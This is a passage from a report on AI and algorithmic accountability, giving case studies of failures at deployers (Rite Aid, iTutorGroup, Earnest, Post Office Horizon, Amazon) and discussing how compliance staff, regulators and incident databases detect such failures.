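Vendors could reduce the need for local tests by publishing more about their products. From January 2025, American regulators required vendors of certified health record systems to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains.

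The government has now dropped the requirement for these "model cards" in a rule completed in October (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule removes 14 certification requirements and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC said the changes would reduce burdens on vendors and health care providers and support innovation (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Hospitals can still ask for the information, but small ones have little power to insist on it.

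Disclosure has limits. Epic had published an AUC for its first sepsis model, but the figure was misleading because of how Epic defined sepsis. To interpret it, a hospital needed to know the definition and have someone who could see why it mattered. Epic agrees that its customers should test locally. It told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that this was consistent with its own guidance, and that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had examined its older models.

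Shared testing would help organisations that have no experts of their own. Mass General Brigham's silent test covered two small rural hospitals, which together had only 102 sepsis cases under the consensus definition. The group's specialists still estimated the AUC there at between 0.86 and 0.92. These hospitals would probably have lacked the staff to run such a test alone. *MN‐AIR (Minnesota AI and Informatics Resource) Hub*, by Nong, Schulte and colleagues, describes a centre that does research and compiles resources on AI for health care organisations of all kinds across Minnesota. The centre offers support but does not replace local tests.

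Employers could borrow the method used in the four-system study of the new sepsis model. Each health system analyzed its own records, and the researchers combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. One hundred small employers could each run the same program on their own records and send back four totals, the numbers of men and women who applied and the numbers of each who passed. An analyst could then compare men and women within each firm before combining the results.

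This could also get around the EU's ban on sharing the sensitive data that deployers use to test for ethnic bias, since totals for large groups generally do not identify anyone. Each employer would still have to meet the strict conditions for using such data, and people in very small groups would need protection. A firm without a statistician could run the program but not design it, so a trade association or regulator would probably have to write it.

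## Case reports: how failures at deployers came to light

The Michigan researchers published the faults they found in their own hospital's sepsis tool. Employers and shops rarely publish such findings, so most public knowledge of their failures comes from regulators, courts, journalists and public inquiries. These sources often record who inside a particular organisation knew about a problem and what they did next, which surveys and experiments do not.

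In three of the five main cases, the company settled and either denied the allegations or neither admitted nor denied them, so much of the detail comes from the regulator's account.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from October 2012 to July 2020, according to Fortune (2023). The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, filed a complaint against the company in December 2023.

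The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid bought facial recognition technology from two vendors and built a database with photos of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest". The software compared these photos with shoppers' faces captured by cameras. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones with an instruction, usually to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

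Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photo of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

A spreadsheet listing the time and place of each alert would have exposed the problem, even to someone who didn't know how the software worked. In those eight months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the photo. A single photo once produced over 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores.

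The company had also skipped the earlier steps of the detection chain. It never asked either vendor for test results, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. It did not measure false matches during its pilot. It also did not check whether errors varied by race or sex, although about 60% of the stores with the technology were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all its stores.

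Rite Aid still received warnings. Customers complained, alerts from distant stores frustrated employees, and an executive told a vendor that one new photo had caused "dozens of false alerts" in a day. The company told employees not to reveal the system to customers, which must have made it harder for people to understand why staff had stopped them.

Rite Aid had compliance staff and outside assessors. Under a 2010 FTC order about its handling of personal information, it had to run a security programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. By January 2020 the accounting firm PwC had warned that Rite Aid was not consistently reassessing its vendors' security. Two years later another firm, Protiviti, reported the same problem, which Rite Aid had failed to fix even though it had been escalated. The complaint mentions no assessor or compliance employee who examined the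 accuracy of the facial recognition, which the 2010 order did not cover.

An internal Rite Aid presentation in favour of expanding its facial recognition system listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Roush (2020), in *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition*, quotes the reporter Jeffrey Dastin, whose sources had described problems with one supplier's system. Gizmodo Australia reported that Reuters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the technology in 33. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped using the system only when it learned that press coverage was imminent.

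Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores (Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023)). But the program ran for nearly eight years in well over 100 stores, which is long and large for a pilot, and many of the FTC's figures appear to come from the alert records.

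### The controls the FTC required

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos and any algorithms derived from them. If Rite Aid later used facial recognition or any similar biometric surveillance, it would need controls covering every step of the detection process.

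| Step | Main controls in the order |
|---|---|
| Know | Put a qualified employee in charge. Assess each system's risks in writing before use and every year. |
| Test | Test before use and every year, under real conditions. Measure the error rate and any differences by race, sex, age or disability. Require vendors by contract to supply the information needed. |
| Recognise | Train operators every year, including on automation bias. Record whether each alert was wrong and what staff did. Review the photos monthly and remove any linked to two or more errors. |
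| Escalate | Investigate every complaint, confirm receipt within seven days and reply within 30 more. Report to the board every year. |
| Act | Stop using the system if there is no sound scientific evidence that it is likely to be accurate, or if a serious risk to consumers is not removed promptly. |

The final control is stricter than the duty to suspend in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. Under the FTC order, a firm without evidence of accuracy has to stop using the system, so it gains nothing by not looking for problems. A similar rule for hiring would bar the retailer from using its scores until somebody had shown that those scores identify good sales assistants.

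Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called the order "a baseline" for an algorithmic fairness programme, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025 after a second bankruptcy, so nobody will learn from the case whether the controls work. The controls would also be a lot of work for a compliance manager who spends most of the week on product safety.

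### iTutorGroup's age filter

iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online, allegedly programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, counted more than 200 rejected applicants.

One applicant uncovered the filter. After an immediate rejection, she reapplied about a day later with the same information but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview (Legal Dive). In effect, she ran a sensitivity analysis, as validators do with vendors' models, without seeing the code or using statistics.

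The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in 2022. The law firm Greenberg Traurig dates the rejections covered by the settlement to March and April 2020. Under a consent decree of September 2023, the company paid $365,000, or at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant, and agreed not to ask for applicants' birth dates before making a job offer. The decree also required anti-discrimination training and five years of EEOC monitoring, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. By the time of the decree, the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing.

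Public accounts of the case do not mention any compliance staff. A lawyer who read the filter's rule would have seen the problem at once, since American law prohibits age discrimination against workers aged 40 and over. The company therefore either had nobody review the filter or ignored what the reviewer found.

The applicant's method worked because the filter rejected everyone over a set age. If the retailer's tool instead took five points off older applicants' scores, reapplying with a later birth date would change the result only for someone whose first score was just below 60, so most people who tried it would not detect the penalty. The compliance manager could detect it more reliably by submitting 50 pairs of test applications and comparing the scores, if the licence allows it.

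### Earnest's lending models

Earnest, a student loan company, built its own models, so it was both vendor and deployer. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that its lending disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. It denied breaking the law.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes two main faults. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, an automatic rule also rejected all applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders (permanent residents), before anyone considered whether they could repay.

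Earnest had a policy that should have caught such problems. Its compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but never received one. The settlement does not record whether the officer asked why. The lack of certifications should have been a warning, since the company was launching new products and models.

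The attorney general also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until 2018, underwriters could override a model's recommendation, but Earnest had no written policy on exceptions and did not routinely record them, so nobody could have analysed whether the overrides helped or harmed particular groups.

The reasons given in rejection letters were also unreliable. Employees chose them from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the real ones, such as the default rate at the applicant's college, and picked another when the right one was missing. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant without being able to see how it had decided. An applicant could not have found the bias from such a letter.

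The college default rate may have continued to influence Earnest's decisions after the company dropped it. Earnest allegedly designed the model for its new student loans, which it launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The retailer could have the same problem if its vendor removes a biased input and then trains the new version on recruiters' past choices.

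The remedy concentrates on the firm's compliance arrangements. Earnest must:

- keep an inventory of its models and automatic rejection rules,
- test them for fair lending every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee,
- appoint an internal team to oversee its algorithms,
- let staff report suspected bias to that team without repercussions,
- keep records of lending decisions for four years,
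- report to the attorney general every year for three years after its first review.

Neither the settlement nor the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), explains what prompted the investigation. The office may have received a complaint or started looking on its own.

### The Post Office's Horizon software

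The British Post Office's use of Horizon, which was accounting software rather than AI, is the best-documented case of an organisation trusting a purchased system over the people who used it. The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999 and required sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local branches, to use it. When a branch had less money than Horizon's records showed, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster responsible. It could also bring its own prosecutions, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data.

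Some of those shortfalls never existed. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs could produce false losses in the accounts, and that a number of senior and more junior employees knew or should have known this. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout its use of the original version of Horizon, which it replaced in 2010.

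The Post Office's lawyers and investigators, who might have been expected to question the Horizon software, used its figures as evidence. A successful challenge to Horizon would have undermined their own cases. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The warning reached the Post Office's lawyers, but courts did not overturn the first convictions until 2020.

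Sub-postmasters did most to expose the problem. Alan Bates began his campaign in about 2003. He and others formed an alliance in 2009 and won their case at the High Court in 2019 (Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026)). In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters". Each sub-postmaster had seen only their own branch's accounts, and many believed that they were the only one with a problem, whereas the Post Office and Fujitsu could have compared thousands of branches.

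The remedy has been mostly money, with more than £1.7 billion paid to victims and 87% of claims settled by October 2026 (Lloyd, *Post Office scandal*, 2026). Consequences for individuals have come more slowly. In June 2026 an Australian disciplinary body was due to consider the case of the Post Office's former general counsel, its most senior lawyer, who led the defence against the sub-postmasters' court case (Computer Weekly, *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, 2026).

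A related case emerged in 2026. Lloyd reports a new investigation into software the Post Office used before Horizon. If the investigators find that it also produced false losses, the failure will have taken more than 25 years to come to light.

The retailer cannot prosecute applicants, but its compliance manager could repeat one of the Post Office's mistakes. If several shop managers complain that the tool is sending them poor candidates, the compliance manager could handle each complaint separately and close it once the vendor says the tool is working normally. Keeping all the complaints in one list would make a pattern easier to see.

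### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Amazon's own engineers caught a failure in a hiring tool before the company relied on it. Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team had begun building the software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

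The engineers corrected the software's treatment of those terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Amazon had advantages that the retailer lacks. Its engineers could inspect the model, had the training data and could see which words changed the score. They were also still experimenting, so stopping caused little disruption compared with withdrawing a tool that an HR office depends on. According to Reuters, the people building the tool found the problem, so the case is better evidence that vendor testing can catch failures than that compliance staff can.

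The public learned of this, which Amazon had not announced, because five people spoke to Jeffrey Dastin, the reporter who later investigated Rite Aid.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the tool did | How long it ran | What compliance staff knew or did | Who exposed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Wrongly matched shoppers to suspected shoplifters | October 2012 to July 2020 | Assessors checked vendors' data security; no record of a check on accuracy | Reuters | Five-year ban, deletion of data, required controls |
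| iTutorGroup | Rejected older applicants | At least March and April 2020 | No public record | A rejected applicant | $365,000, new policies, training, monitoring |
| Earnest | Penalised some groups of loan applicants | One input until 2017, one rule until 2023 | Never received the required certifications | The attorney general; what prompted this is not public | $2.5 million, yearly tests, inventory, oversight team |
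| Horizon | Reported false losses in branch accounts | Original version from 1999 to 2010 | Lawyers relied on the data and had a warning by 2013 | Sub-postmasters | More than £1.7 billion in compensation |
| Amazon | Marked down women's résumés | 2014 to early 2017, in development | No public record; engineers found the bias | Engineers inside, then Reuters | Amazon abandoned it |

Compliance staff exposed none of the five failures. Their role is at least partly documented in three, each with a different weak point. Rite Aid's assessors looked only at data security. Earnest's officer relied on certificates that nobody sent. The Post Office's lawyers had a stake in the system's accuracy.

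In at least three cases, the failures came to light through people affected by a tool or reporters who talked to insiders. Rite Aid's customers knew they were not shoplifters, and sub-postmasters knew they had not stolen. Applicants to the retailer have less evidence of a failure, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether she deserved the job. Derek Mobley sued Workday only after many rejections.

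### Inspections before a complaint

In November 2024 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reported on proactive audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, or collected far more personal information than they needed. Some vendors had also wrongly classed themselves as mere data processors.

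The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the vendors accepted all of them in full or in part. The audits were voluntary, so the worst vendors may have declined them. The inspectors still found features that a customer could also have found. For example, the retailer's compliance manager could log in as a recruiter and look for a filter by sex, or ask the vendor whether the tool guesses ethnicity.

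The ICO has checked employers less closely, since its later work on recruitment relied on evidence that they volunteered. Even so, it found signs of weak human oversight without waiting for a public failure. The European Central Bank's inspections of bank models and the New York State Comptroller's review of published bias audits also found faults that no complaint had revealed. Inspections therefore give a better idea of how common faults are than case files do, although they rarely establish whether anyone suffered harm.

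### Failures that never become public

A compliance manager who finds and corrects a biased cut-off has no reason to tell a journalist, so such successes are mostly missing from the public record. A compliance function could therefore catch most failures and still appear ineffective in that record.

Failures that compliance staff catch early are surely much less likely to become public than those they miss. To illustrate with invented rates, the public might learn of 2% of the failures caught early and 25% of those missed.

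| | Staff catch 60% | Staff catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Caught early | 600 | 900 |
| Caught early and made public | 12 | 18 |
| Missed | 400 | 100 |
| Missed and made public | 100 | 25 |
| Share of public cases that staff missed | 89% | 58% |

The five cases here cannot show how often compliance functions fail, because failures that compliance staff catch are less likely to reach the newspapers. Even if staff caught nine failures in ten, they would have missed most of the ones reported there. The selection also favours long, dramatic failures over small ones, because the cases are well known.

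Legal files are also biased, because regulators write them to win. The Massachusetts settlement repeatedly alleges that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair, and evidence of ignored warnings supports that claim. The case is weaker if nobody at the firm noticed a problem, so regulators may be less likely to pursue it. Ignored warnings are therefore probably more common in these files than in failures generally.

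The record also favours failures that outsiders can see. Reuters could count cameras, and an applicant could change her date of birth. Outsiders have no similar way to detect a tool that lowers women's scores by a few points, or a recruiter who defers to it. If these subtler failures are common, the public record understates how much compliance staff miss, which counteracts the bias from early catches. We cannot tell from the files which effect is larger.

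### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. The best known, the public AI Incident Database, relies heavily on press reports, so it does not correct the bias in which failures become news. Its material on Rite Aid includes a summary of the FTC's complaint, which the agency had already made public.

Such databases can still help a deployer. Before signing a licence, the retailer's compliance manager could search for the vendor's name and for failures of similar tools. The manager could also use the entries to design tests. After reading about Amazon, for example, the manager could submit two applications that are identical except that one mentions a women's football team.

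Databases are much less useful for measuring how often failures happen. They do not record how many organisations use a tool without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. A rise in entries could mean more failures, more use of AI or more journalists covering it. The entries also seldom describe what compliance staff knew, because early news reports rarely include that information. In Rite Aid's case, those details became public only with the FTC's complaint, more than three years after Reuters' investigation.

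The EU requirement to report serious incidents to authorities could produce fuller records from December 2027, when it starts to apply to hiring tools. Those records will still omit any failure that nobody at the deployer or vendor recognises, and most problems that a firm fixes before they become serious.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. An employer that reported catching a biased hiring cut-off would have no such protection, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might ask to see the report.
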